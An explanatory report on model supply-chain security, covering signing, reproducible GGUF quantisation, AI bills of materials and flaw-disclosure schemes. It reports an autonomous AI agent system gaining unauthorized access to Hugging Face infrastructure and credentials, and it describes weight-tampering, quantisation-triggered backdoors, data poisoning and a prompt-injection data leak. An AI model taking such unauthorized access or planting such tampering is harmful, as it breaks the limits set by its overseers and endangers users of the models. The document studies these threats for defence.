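NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog with OMS, according to its *Model Signature Verification*, and gives users instructions for checking the signatures. HiddenLayer, a security company whose staff helped write the specification, says Google's model hub Kaggle is adopting OMS too. Adopting OMS is easier for NVIDIA than for most because it controls both the models and the catalogue. Hugging Face, by contrast, hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), and their publishers range from large companies to individuals.

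A signature protects users only if they check it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking remains a manual step when companies download models to their servers. Red Hat distributes a tool that can check signatures automatically before a model starts, but only for workloads that the company using the tool has labelled.

OpenSSF wants hubs to sign each uploaded model using the identity of the uploader's account, verify the signature and display the result. Even a fine-tuner who had never heard of signing would then publish signed models. But these signatures would depend on the security of the hub and its accounts. Someone who stole the fine-tuner's password could upload a malicious model and get a valid signature for it.

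In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system gained unauthorized access to part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure and several of its credentials, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI later revealed that its models had been involved (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models. But an intruder who could replace a model might also be able to replace the scan results and hashes that the hub displays. Users could still detect the change by checking a signature made with a key that the model's maker kept elsewhere. Hubs could offer automatic signing to everyone and also display signatures that publishers make with their own keys.

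### Why quantised copies are hard to verify

People who run models on their own computers often use quantised copies made by someone other than the original developer. The developer's signature does not match these copies. The person who made a copy can sign it, but that signature shows only who made it, not whether it is faithful to the original, so a dishonest quantiser could sign a sabotaged copy.

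The alternative is to repeat the quantisation. If an independent person starts from the developer's signed weights, follows the same steps and gets exactly the same file, then nobody tampered with the copy during quantisation. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied how often this is possible for GGUF files. They describe quantisation as a function:

*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*)

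Here *Q* is the quantised file and *T* is the quantisation process. The inputs are:

- *W*, the weights before quantisation
- *θ*, the recipe, which sets the precision of each part of the model
- *C*, calibration statistics that show which weights matter most
- *M*, the other contents of the file, such as the tokenizer and chat template
- *E*, the build environment, which includes the version of the quantisation program, the compiler that built it, the compiler's settings and the type of processor.

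An outsider needs all five to be sure of getting the same file. Liu and Tsai measure how often that is possible with the Independent Verifiability Rate (IVR):

IVR = number of files an outsider can reproduce bit for bit ÷ number of files evaluated

In August 2026, the researchers selected the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights file, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They read the header of one file from each repository, where GGUF stores descriptive information, and searched the model card for anything the header left out.

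None of the 198 repositories recorded the build environment, so the IVR was 0/198. For 148 repositories, however, an outsider could obtain both the full-precision weights and any calibration statistics. That figure counts weights held in the original model's repository, and it is 111 if the GGUF repository itself must supply them. Nineteen model cards named the release of llama.cpp, the program that quantised the model, but none named the compiler or the type of processor.

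The zero result means that records were missing, not that the files are impossible to reproduce. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed that part of the test from its header alone. An outsider can still guess the environment, rebuild the file and check whether it matches. Liu and Tsai showed that this works for at least three of the 198 files but did not try it on the whole sample.

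### Supplying the missing settings

To find out what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories, one at roughly 4 bits per weight and one at 8 bits from each. All four repositories came from a publisher who discloses more than most, including the full-precision weights, the calibration statistics and the llama.cpp release.

With only the information on the model cards, they could reproduce one of the eight files. Two further pieces of information made the difference.

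The model cards gave a standard label for the 4-bit format, but for three of the four models the label was not the exact recipe, because the publisher had kept some parts at higher precision than it implies. Anyone rebuilding a model can copy these choices from the finished file's header. For one model, Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce all 23 quantised versions that the publisher offered. They reproduced none from the label alone and all 23 once they had the recipe.

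The other was a compiler setting that affects rounding. A processor can calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in two steps, rounding after each, or in one combined step, rounding only at the end. For example, a computer that kept two significant digits would calculate 1.2 × 1.2 − 1.4 as 0 in two steps, because it would round 1.44 to 1.4 before subtracting, but as 0.04 in one step. Real processors keep far more digits, but a tiny difference can still make the quantiser choose a different scale for a block of weights, which changes the numbers it stores.

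With both pieces of information, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of the eight files on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs and servers. On arm64, the type in recent Macs, they reproduced five. Two of the arm64 failures were harmless because the files differed from the published ones only in how they encoded some zeros. The file that failed on both processors was made with an older llama.cpp release, whose output also depends on the processor's instruction set. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations without finding the one the publisher used.

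The calibration statistics were a further obstacle. Liu and Tsai recalculated them for one model from the same text and the same release. None of the 186 entries matched exactly, although the typical difference was only about 0.005%. When they quantised the model with their own statistics, 141 of its 335 *tensors* (blocks of weights) came out different. A publisher therefore has to supply the actual statistics, not just a description of how they were made.

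Changing one compiler setting can fix the rounding problem. Liu and Tsai tested four quantisation formats on an arm64 and an x86 computer. With default settings, three of the four gave different files on the two machines. When they told the compiler not to combine the steps, all four gave identical files. *Perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. They tested quality on only one model in one format, so the loss of quality could be larger for others. A proposal to make this setting the default in llama.cpp was still awaiting a decision in September 2026.

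### Comparison with Debian

Software developers faced the same problem with ordinary programs, because users receive a compiled program and have to trust that it matches the published source code. The *reproducible builds* movement set out to let anyone compile the source again and get an identical program. Its testers build each software package twice in deliberately different environments and compare the results. More than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a free operating system, now pass this test.

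Debian's success took about a decade, and some of its methods transfer to models better than others. Many differences between two builds of a program are incidental, such as the build time or a folder name, and developers can standardise or remove them. In quantised models the differences are in the weights, so developers can't simply strip them out. Debian also uses *.buildinfo* files to record each package's build environment. GGUF publishers could publish a similar short record of the llama.cpp release, processor type and compiler settings.

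Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantises a model should sign a manifest of all five inputs, with hashes of the original weights and the calibration statistics. Independent rebuilders would repeat the process and publish their results in a public log. Ordinary users, few of whom would rebuild a model themselves, would only have to look up the result. Liu and Tsai examined specifications for model signing, a draft from an individual contributor to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and a format for AI bills of materials. None of these requires both the calibration statistics and a full description of the environment.

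### What exact re-derivation cannot catch

If honest rebuilders always get the same file, a change to even one weight will show up as a different hash. But if honest results vary, a rebuilder who gets a different file cannot tell whether the cause is tampering or a different compiler.

Liu and Tsai measured how much an attacker could hide in this variation. About two million small changes at random positions in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, just under 0.2% of the weights they examined, could pass as normal differences. An attacker who chose the positions carefully needed far fewer. They got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by making tiny changes to the numbers that represent one word, and none of their statistical tests detected the changes. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried. They therefore recommend exact comparison rather than relying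 on statistical tests.

Exact comparison tests only whether someone quantised the model faithfully. Earlier researchers showed that an attacker can prepare full-precision weights that behave normally until someone quantises them. An honest quantiser would then produce a harmful model, and everyone who rebuilt it would get the same harmful file. Similarly, a manifest can prove which calibration statistics the quantiser used, but not that they were harmless. Catching either problem requires testing the quantised model's behaviour.

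### Where the chain breaks for the online shop

Suppose that the laboratory, the fine-tuner and the reposter all signed their files.

| File | Signer | What the signature would establish | What would remain unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's chat model | Laboratory | The laboratory released these exact files | That the model is safe |
| RetailChat | Fine-tuner | The fine-tuner released these exact files | That RetailChat came from the laboratory's model, and that it is safe |
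| The quantised copy | Reposter | The reposter released this exact file | That it is a faithful copy of RetailChat, and that it is safe |

The first gap in verification is at the fine-tuner, who can verify the laboratory's model before training but cannot easily prove to anyone else that RetailChat came from it. To repeat the training, an outsider would need the retailer's private conversations and probably the same hardware and software. The fine-tuner could include the hash of the laboratory's model in the signed folder or name the model in an AI bill of materials, but either would only be the fine-tuner's own statement.

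Verification fails again at the reposter, but this failure is easier to fix. If the reposter published the recipe, the calibration statistics and the build environment, anyone could check the quantised copy against RetailChat. Without those records, the shop would know which account had uploaded the file but not what the account's owner had done to it.

More simply, the shop could download RetailChat directly from the fine-tuner, check the signature and quantise the model itself. The download would be about 16 gigabytes, and llama.cpp can quantise a model on an ordinary processor. The shop would no longer have to trust the reposter, but it would still depend on the fine-tuner's account of where RetailChat came from. It would also need to run its safety tests on the quantised version it planned to use.

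## Can a model's parts and ancestry be listed in a form machines can read?

The fine-tuner can explain on a model card where RetailChat came from, but a company that uses hundreds of models needs this information in a form its software can search. The SPDX and CycloneDX formats have fields for a model's datasets, licence and ancestors. Most of these fields are optional, and publishers often leave them empty. Even a complete list records only what its author states about the model's origin.

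### What a software list leaves out

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a nested inventory of the components in a program. If someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company can search its SBOMs to find which of its products contain that component. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

On 29 July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies updated their guidance on the minimum contents of a software bill of materials (SBOM). *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* lists 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author and date, and eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm and dependencies. SBOM authors who leave a field empty should state whether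 they don't know the information or are withholding it.

These fields apply to AI software too, but they miss much of what matters about a model. An SBOM may leave out files that are not code, which could include training data and even weights. CISA also defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. RetailChat runs without the laboratory's original file, so by this definition the laboratory's model is not one of its dependencies, although most of RetailChat's abilities probably come from that model.

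An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is meant to add the missing information:

- *Training data*: if a dataset turns out to contain poisoned examples, users need to find the models that learned from it.
- *Base model and fine-tuning steps*: a model can inherit flaws from its base, and fine-tuning can weaken its safeguards.
- *Licences*: the base model and the datasets may each come with conditions that bind later users.
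- *Evaluation results*: nobody can tell how a model behaves by reading its weights.

### SPDX and CycloneDX

SPDX is a project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports open-source software. Version 2.2.1 became an international standard, ISO/IEC 5962, in 2021, but SPDX had no fields for AI until version 3.0 in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group open to anyone wrote the AI fields over 82 meetings. The group considered 103 candidate fields and kept 20 for models and 18 for datasets. It made only five of the model fields and six of the dataset fields compulsory, because it valued wide adoption over completeness.

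The five compulsory fields for a model are its version, supplier, release time, download location and primary purpose, all of which SPDX also uses for ordinary software. The draft international edition (ISO, 2026) lists 15 further fields specific to AI, all optional. A publisher could therefore conform without disclosing anything about training, limitations or test results. The dataset fields also require a download location, which is awkward for private data such as the retailer's conversations.

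SPDX is stricter about licences. Its online specification, *AI*, requires exactly one "declared" and one "concluded" licence for each model. The declared licence is the one found in the files, and the concluded licence is the one the list's author believes applies. If the reposter had put a permissive licence on the quantised copy, a careful author could declare that licence but conclude that the laboratory's stricter one still governs the model. But the author may also enter "no assertion", even without having looked.

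CycloneDX is a format from OWASP. A CycloneDX list that covers models is called an ML-BOM (machine learning bill of materials). Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (ECMA-424, 2025) made version 1.7 an industry standard. In this version, a "model card" object holds structured information about a model. Authors "should" include a model card for every model, according to the documentation of SBoM, a software library that supports the format.

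| Information about a model | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, version, supplier, release time, download location, primary purpose | Name, version, type, description, package address |
| Ancestry | Relationships such as "descendantOf" | List of ancestors under "pedigree" |
| Training data | "trainedOn" relationship to a dataset with its own fields; preprocessing | Links to datasets |
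| Design and training | Type of model, hyperparameters (training settings), free text on training | Learning approach, architecture, hyperparameters, tokenizer |
| Use | Domain, application, whether the system acts without people | Task, inputs, outputs, languages, intended uses |
| Evaluation | Metrics and their decision thresholds | Quantitative analysis |
| Limits and risks | Limitations, safety risk level, explainability, use of sensitive personal data, standards followed | Limitations, biases, ethical considerations |
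| Licence | Declared and concluded | Licences |
| Energy | Consumption in training, fine-tuning and use | Consumption |

The two formats record ancestry differently. SPDX treats it as a link between two separate entries, and the author can mark a set of links as complete or incomplete. CycloneDX puts the ancestors inside the model's own entry. Following the pattern in OWASP CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*, the core of an entry for the reposter's copy would look like this:

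```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "RetailChat-4bit",
  "version": "1.0",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "RetailChat",
        "version": "1.0"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

If RetailChat's list named the laboratory's model in the same way, a program could trace RetailChat's ancestry back to the original model without anyone reading a model card.

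According to Rajbahadur and colleagues, organisations often prefer SPDX for licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format and names these two.

Both formats are changing. In June 2026 ISO still listed SPDX 3.0 as a draft at the close-of-voting stage, so the published international standard did not yet include the AI fields. SPDX (2026) had already released a test version of 3.1 in January. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 Coming Soon* gives autumn 2026 as the release date for version 2.0 and December as the expected date of Ecma's approval.

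### The G7's minimum elements

The main government guidance on AIBOMs is a May 2026 document from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026). Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries published it with the European Commission. It has 50 elements in seven clusters. The model cluster has 13 elements and the dataset cluster has ten. The other clusters cover the AIBOM itself, the AI system, its infrastructure, its security and its performance.

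The guidance is voluntary, and the working group states that it creates no requirements or standards, so this report treats it as a framework. CISA helped write the guidance and refers readers to it, but added no AI fields to its own document in July.

For openly shared models, the most important question is where to record the models they were derived from. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group put lineage under "model description", together with capabilities and known limitations, rather than in an element of its own. A publisher could therefore fill in the description without naming a base model, and a program that checked for empty fields would not detect the omission. A separate element on dependencies can also record that one component is largely derived from another, though its examples come from ordinary software.

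The G7 document handles shared authorship better than CISA's because it allows a list to include several producers for one model, including those that trained and fine-tuned it, whereas CISA's asks for only one producer per component. Under the G7 approach, an AIBOM for RetailChat could list both the laboratory and the fine-tuner.

Evaluation results fit less well. The performance cluster covers security metrics and operational figures such as uptime. The share of dangerous requests that RetailChat refuses has no obvious place in it, so the fine-tuner would probably have to link to the model card instead.

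### A measurement of 97,940 models

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much of this information programs can collect from Hugging Face. They started with records of 2,942,466 public models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each one, a free OWASP tool read the repository and generated an AIBOM in CycloneDX format. Neither the publishers nor the researchers filled in missing information by hand.

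The same tool scored each list out of 100. It awards up to 20 points each for required fields, metadata and basic details of the model, 30 for model-card information and 10 for links to outside sources. Within each category, points are proportional to the number of fields present. The tool then deducts a percentage if too many important fields are missing.

The average score was 54.31, and all scores fell between 46.6 and 68.7. These scores overstate how well the lists describe the models, because every list earned the full 20 points for required fields, such as the name of the format and a serial number, which describe only the list itself. On average, the lists had only 19.51% of the model-card fields.

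| Field | Share of lists that had it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a version-controlled source | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Hyperparameters | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |
| Intended use, ethical considerations, evaluation metrics, information about training | 0% |

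Erfan and colleagues attribute much of the incompleteness to poor documentation in the repositories. When a repository linked to a paper and named its datasets, 49.04% of the lists included technical limitations, compared with 7.16% when it did neither. They acknowledge that the tool's limits may also have affected which fields appeared.

The tool probably produced the zeros by not recognising intended uses and test results or not putting them in the expected fields, since at least some of the 97,940 publishers are likely to have stated them. The figures for licences and datasets are more believable because Hugging Face stores both as separate metadata. They suggest that a company relying on automatic lists would find no licence for about a quarter of these models and no dataset for about 60%.

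Many of the 269 lists with the top score belonged to quantised or reposted versions of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. A reposter knows less about a model than its developer does, but can still score well by copying a detailed model card, because the score does not measure whether the copied details are true of the new file.

The researchers collected base-model information from Hugging Face but reported no base-model field or figures, so a list could apparently score well without naming any of a model's ancestors.

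### Inconsistent lists for ordinary software

SBOMs for ordinary software are older and simpler than AIBOMs, but practitioners still struggle with them. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 meeting with 12 participants from six US government agencies. The participants said different tools still produced different SBOMs for the same software. Some vendors supplied only partial lists, or said they used open-source components without specifying which. Others said they could not produce an SBOM at all.

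One participant dealt with this by asking vendors for their source code and generating the SBOM from it. Nobody can generate an equivalent list from a model's weights, so model buyers depend more on the publisher's honesty and record-keeping than software buyers do.

Participants also wanted a way to mark information that a vendor had deliberately removed. CISA's 2026 guidance addresses this by distinguishing withheld information from unknown information. Hamer and colleagues spoke to a small group about software in general, so their report shows what can go wrong with such lists but not how often it happens with AIBOMs.

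### An AIBOM for the quantised copy

The reposter in the running example could write the following AIBOM. Its details are invented, like those of the fine-tuner's card. The last column shows whether the reposter could know each entry first-hand.

| Entry | Value | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | RetailChat-4bit, 1.0 | Reposter |
| File hash | Computed from the 4-bit file | Reposter |
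| Quantisation | Recipe, calibration statistics, llama.cpp release, compiler settings, processor type | Reposter |
| Parent | RetailChat 1.0, with the hash of its weights | Reposter, from the files it downloaded |
| Earlier ancestor | The laboratory's chat model, version 2.1 | Fine-tuner |
| Fine-tuning data | 40,000 private customer service conversations | Fine-tuner |
| Original training data | Unknown to the author of this list | Laboratory |
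| Licence | The laboratory's licence, according to RetailChat's card | Laboratory, for its own model; fine-tuner, for any added terms |
| Refusal of dangerous requests, RetailChat | 91% of 500 | Fine-tuner |
| Refusal of dangerous requests, this copy | Not tested | Reposter, by running the test |

The reposter has no good reason to omit the first four entries, since they describe its own work and the files it handled. SPDX also has separate fields for recording how someone built a file, including the tools, parameters and environment. A reposter could use them to publish the settings others need to reproduce the copy.

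For the next four entries, the reposter can only repeat what others have disclosed. If the fine-tuner had left the laboratory's model off the card, the reposter could not have listed it, and the online shop would not know whose safety tests or licence to look up. Each party could solve this by publishing a list for its own step and linking to the previous one. CISA allows SBOM authors to do this for ordinary components, as long as the recipient can open all the linked lists.

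The last two rows need to stay separate, so that a program does not apply RetailChat's 91% to the quantised copy.

### Declared and proven ancestry

All the ancestry in this list is declared by the reposter and the fine-tuner, and signing the list would not verify their claims.

A filled field can still be uninformative or wrong. In the Hugging Face study, nearly every list had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions had any real content. If a fine-tuner named the wrong base model, or chose a permissive licence that the laboratory's terms did not allow, the field would still count as filled. Erfan and colleagues cite earlier research by Pepe and colleagues, who found that models on Hugging Face came with little information about their training datasets and licences. Pepe and colleagues also examined possible conflicts between the licences of models and those of the software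 projects that used them.

Adding hashes makes a declaration more precise. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends that an AIBOM refer to datasets by fixed identifiers and hashes instead of including the data. The fine-tuner could publish the hash of the file of private conversations without revealing any of them. In a later dispute, an auditor with access to the file could check that it was the one listed. But the hash would not prove that the fine-tuner had trained RetailChat on that file.

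Proving a model's ancestry requires evidence about how it was made. For the quantised copy, an outsider can repeat the quantisation and compare the files. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat, but it usually leaves most of the weights close to their original values, so someone who has both sets of weights can compare them. A close match would be strong evidence that the models are related, though not of which came first or what happened in between.

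Another approach is to record the evidence during training, as do several research systems that Erfan and colleagues describe. AIBoMGen writes and signs the AIBOM as the model trains, and includes hashes of the datasets. Atlas, Laminator and AICert rely on protected hardware, which can sign a record of a computation's inputs and outputs so that users do not have to trust the developer's account. With such a system, the fine-tuner could show that RetailChat started from the laboratory's exact weights. However, the fine-tuner would have to use it from the beginning, so it cannot prove the ancestry of models already on the hubs.

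## How are flaws in published models reported, numbered and fixed?

Software developers have an established way to report, number and fix security flaws, and it also works for the programs that load and run AI models. It works less well for the models themselves, where a flaw in behaviour may have no number and no patch, and people who use modified copies may never learn of the flaw.

### How the process works for software

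Suppose a security researcher discovers that a specially made model file can take over any computer that opens it with a certain loading program. The researcher and the program's developer would normally follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately, and both sides keep it quiet while the developer prepares a fix.
2. The developer *triages* the report, which means reproducing the flaw and judging how urgent it is.
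3. An authorised organisation gives the flaw a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public list. The CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0* call these organisations CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs. Many are suppliers that number flaws in their own products.
4. An analyst rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).
5. The developer corrects the faulty code and releases a new version.
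6. The developer publishes an advisory, and the CNA publishes a record that lists the affected versions.
7. Companies that use the program in their own products issue VEX statements, which tell customers whether each product is affected. A company that had switched off the faulty function could declare its product unaffected.

Security scanners can then use the CVE number and the list of versions to find vulnerable copies automatically.

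The process is under strain even for software. NIST adds severity scores and other details to CVE records in its own database, but in April 2026 it narrowed the range of flaws it analyses, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The CVE Program's (2026) notes from a July forum describe open-source maintainers struggling with duplicate, false and overlong reports written by AI tools. Someone who fine-tunes models alone would probably cope no better with such reports.

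### Why weights don't fit the process

A single bad answer rarely proves that a model has a flaw. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, citing earlier work by Cattell and colleagues, note that a reported problem has to be statistically significant.

According to its model card, RetailChat, the fine-tuned model in the running example, refuses 91% of plainly dangerous requests. Suppose a reporter sends the fine-tuner 20 such requests that RetailChat answered. This is little evidence against the card's figure, because at a 9% failure rate anyone who tried about 220 requests would expect to find 20 failures. But if the reporter had drawn 200 similar requests at random and RetailChat had answered 40, the report would be strong evidence against the figure, because a 9% failure rate would produce about 18 failures on average and very rarely 40.

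Fixing the flaw is also harder. A programmer can often fix software by changing only a few lines of code, but a weights file has no such lines to correct when a model answers dangerous requests. The laboratory would have to train the model further, which could change other behaviour, and then test it again.

If the laboratory released a corrected version 2.2 of its chat model, the flaw would remain in every existing copy, including RetailChat, whose weights derive from version 2.1. To remove it, the fine-tuner would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version, the reposter quantise the result, and the online shop replace its file. A scanner that looked for the laboratory's model by name and version would miss all of these derivatives, because each has its own name and numbering.

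According to minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, the CVE record format doesn't yet have the fields needed to show how a flaw passes from one product to another. The CVE Board (2026) discussed a pilot in which suppliers add their own product's status to the record of a flaw in a component they use. The pilot is for software, but the same arrangement would suit models. The fine-tuner could mark RetailChat as affected without waiting for the laboratory, which may not know that RetailChat exists.

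### What the CVE programme will number

The CVE programme treats an AI flaw as a vulnerability only if it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules* quotes a 2024 rule that prohibits CNAs from deciding whether to assign a CVE number solely by the type of technology, with artificial intelligence given as an example.

Prompt injection can therefore qualify when it defeats an application's security. CVE-2024-3303, a record reproduced by CIRCL, describes a flaw in GitLab, a software development platform. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs). The record assigns the flaw to GitLab, not to a language model, and lists the affected versions, so customers knew which update to install.

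The CVE programme's working group on AI, formed in August 2024 according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, has drafted a playbook on when AI flaws should receive CVE numbers. When the group presented the draft on 1 October 2025, it emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models and not in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025). The draft covers prompt injection and bugs in how programs load model files. Board members asked for clearer guidance on what separates a vulnerability from a weakness or an exploit, and had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

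More recent work has focused on using AI to find flaws in ordinary software. The July 2026 forum discussed this but reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the CVE Program. In a separate pilot, the programme lets leading AI companies assign numbers to flaws they find in other suppliers' products.

AI-related entries are a small part of the CVE list. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025, and identified about 1.57%, or roughly 2,000, as relevant to AI. About two-thirds of these concerned traditional vulnerabilities. Most bad behaviour by a model would never qualify for a CVE number, so the low share does not show that models have few flaws.

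### Where suppliers draw the line

OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own products. It generally reserves them for important, exploitable flaws in software that it distributes, and generally doesn't assign them to problems on its servers. Its policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other unsafe model behaviour, which OpenAI asks people to report through separate channels.

Leaving out server problems makes sense because OpenAI can fix them without its customers doing anything. A number is most useful when users have to act, for instance by installing an update. By that reasoning, flaws in open weights need numbers more than flaws in hosted models do, because only the people who hold copies of the weights can replace them. Yet the policy makes no exception for models whose weights anyone can download.

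NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVE numbers to flaws in models. It proposes two tests: whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that a number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks a model flaw almost never meets either test, because any model with unrestricted access is open to the same families of attack. It compares a model to a database that correctly answers a malicious query, where the fault is in the application that passed on the query.

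NVIDIA allows one possible exception, when someone deliberately poisons a model's training data so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour. The resulting weights are a specific, traceable object, so a CVE number might help.

The argument is convincing for general attacks, because the shop could not act on a number for "language models can be jailbroken". The argument is weaker for differences between models. RetailChat refuses fewer dangerous requests than the laboratory's model, so a warning about it would give the shop a reason to choose another model. This case passes NVIDIA's second test but fails the first, because weaker refusals are mainly a safety problem. NVIDIA also publishes models, so it has an interest in what the numbers are assigned to.

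Many companies give outsiders no way to report either kind of problem. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. The policies generally covered unauthorised access to data and model extraction, but often excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations.

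### A numbering scheme for hazards

Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose keeping CVE numbers for security flaws in models. Publishers would offer a confidential way to report these flaws, and if a publisher refused to assign a number, the reporter could appeal to the CVE programme. For safety hazards, they propose a parallel system with its own numbers, called *Common Flaws and Exposures* (CFE). Much of the design comes from a scheme that Cattell and colleagues published earlier in 2024.

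A report to the fine-tuner about RetailChat would go through these steps:

1. The reporter checks the model card. If the behaviour falls within the card's stated exclusions, the fine-tuner will probably close the report as invalid.
2. The reporter sends the evidence to the fine-tuner, who tries to confirm it.
3. If the fine-tuner accepts the report, a neutral committee assigns a CFE number.
4. If the fine-tuner rejects it, the reporter can take the dispute to a separate panel.
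5. If the report succeeds, the hazard enters a public database, and the fine-tuner publishes an advisory that refers to it.

The panel's main job would be to judge evidence. If it suspected the reporter had picked only the worst answers, it could ask the fine-tuner for data from a fairer sample. The panel and the model's maker would then decide together whether the data were too sensitive to show the reporter. This would protect private data, but it could leave the reporter unable to challenge the evidence used to reject the claim. Sidhpurwala and colleagues also suggest that members of the committee help start the panel. Someone who had assigned a number might then have to judge a dispute about it, so the two bodies would need separate members fairly soon.

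The last part of the proposal is HEX (Hazards Exposure eXchange), a counterpart to VEX. A HEX statement would identify where the hazard entered a model and list each use as affected, unaffected, fixed or under investigation. It would also give a reason, such as guardrails being in place or further training having removed the problem. The reposter could mark its quantised copy as affected, and the shop could mark its customer service tool as unaffected because a filter blocks dangerous requests.

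A CFE number combined with an AI bill of materials could solve part of the inheritance problem. If RetailChat's bill of materials listed the laboratory's model as its parent, a program could look up the parent's known hazards and warn the shop. The warning would only be a reason to test, because fine-tuning can remove a hazard or make it worse. HEX was only an outline in the 2024 paper, which called for more research on its fields.

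### Can a publisher define a hazard away?

Whether a report is valid depends on the model card, so if the card described RetailChat as having no protections, the model's weak refusals would count as a disclosed limitation rather than a hazard.

The card is still worth using because, without a stated purpose, the fine-tuner could receive complaints that a shopping assistant gives poor medical advice, and the panel would have no agreed basis for rejecting them. A publisher that sets a narrow scope may also lose sales, since a bank that reads the card is unlikely to buy a model whose developer disclaims every safety problem.

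That pressure is much weaker for free models, because the reposter has no customers to lose and many people choose a download by its size and popularity. A publisher could also narrow the card after receiving a report. The panel could prevent this by judging each report against the card that was public when the reporter found the problem, which would require hubs to keep old versions of cards.

It would also help to separate two decisions that the proposal combines, whether the publisher has broken a promise and whether the public should know about the behaviour. The committee could number any well-supported report and mark some as "outside the publisher's scope". The shop would then learn about RetailChat's weak refusals even if the fine-tuner had disclaimed them, and could decide whether they mattered for its own tool. CVE already does something similar with disputed records, which present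 both sides and leave users to decide how to respond. Some members of the CVE Board defended that policy in October 2025, while others wanted a group with several perspectives to make a final decision.

The committee could refuse to recognise any exclusion for the most serious hazards, such as sexual content involving children. Publishers would probably accept a short list of such hazards more readily than a duty to fix everything.

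### Trials and rival proposals

An exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 tested some of these ideas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) describes how 495 hackers looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants earned money if they showed that the model's documentation needed to change. The exercise treated correcting the documentation as a remedy, which is realistic for weights that are already in circulation. But the judges came from OLMo's own safety programme, so the exercise did not test judging by a neutral panel.

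The main rival proposal is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues. It calls for a standard report form, company programmes that accept reports of a wide range of flaws, and legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules. It also proposes a centre that would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect. The centre would address a weakness in the CFE process, which begins with a single model maker. A jailbreak that works on the laboratory's model may also work on RetailChat, its quantised copy and unrelated models from other companies, and the centre could warn everyone responsible for them before the method became public.

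*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes a dedicated database of AI vulnerabilities supported by AI bills of materials. This would make it easier to search for vulnerabilities by component, but the database could list only the derivatives that publishers had declared.

Severity scores need work too. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System* describes CVSS as insufficient for AI, partly because retraining a model or rewording a prompt can silently change the model's behaviour. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that organisations need a common severity scale because nobody will ever eliminate jailbreaks. A useful score would probably have to include how often an attack works and how harmful the answers are. The fine-tuner could then deal with a method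 that reliably produces weapon instructions before one that occasionally produces insults.

### Flagged models that people still use

Warnings often fail to reach users even when a model's flaw resembles an ordinary software flaw. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) starts with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. The company flagged files that could run harmful code when loaded, hidden backdoors in a model's architecture, and unsafe operations while a model runs.

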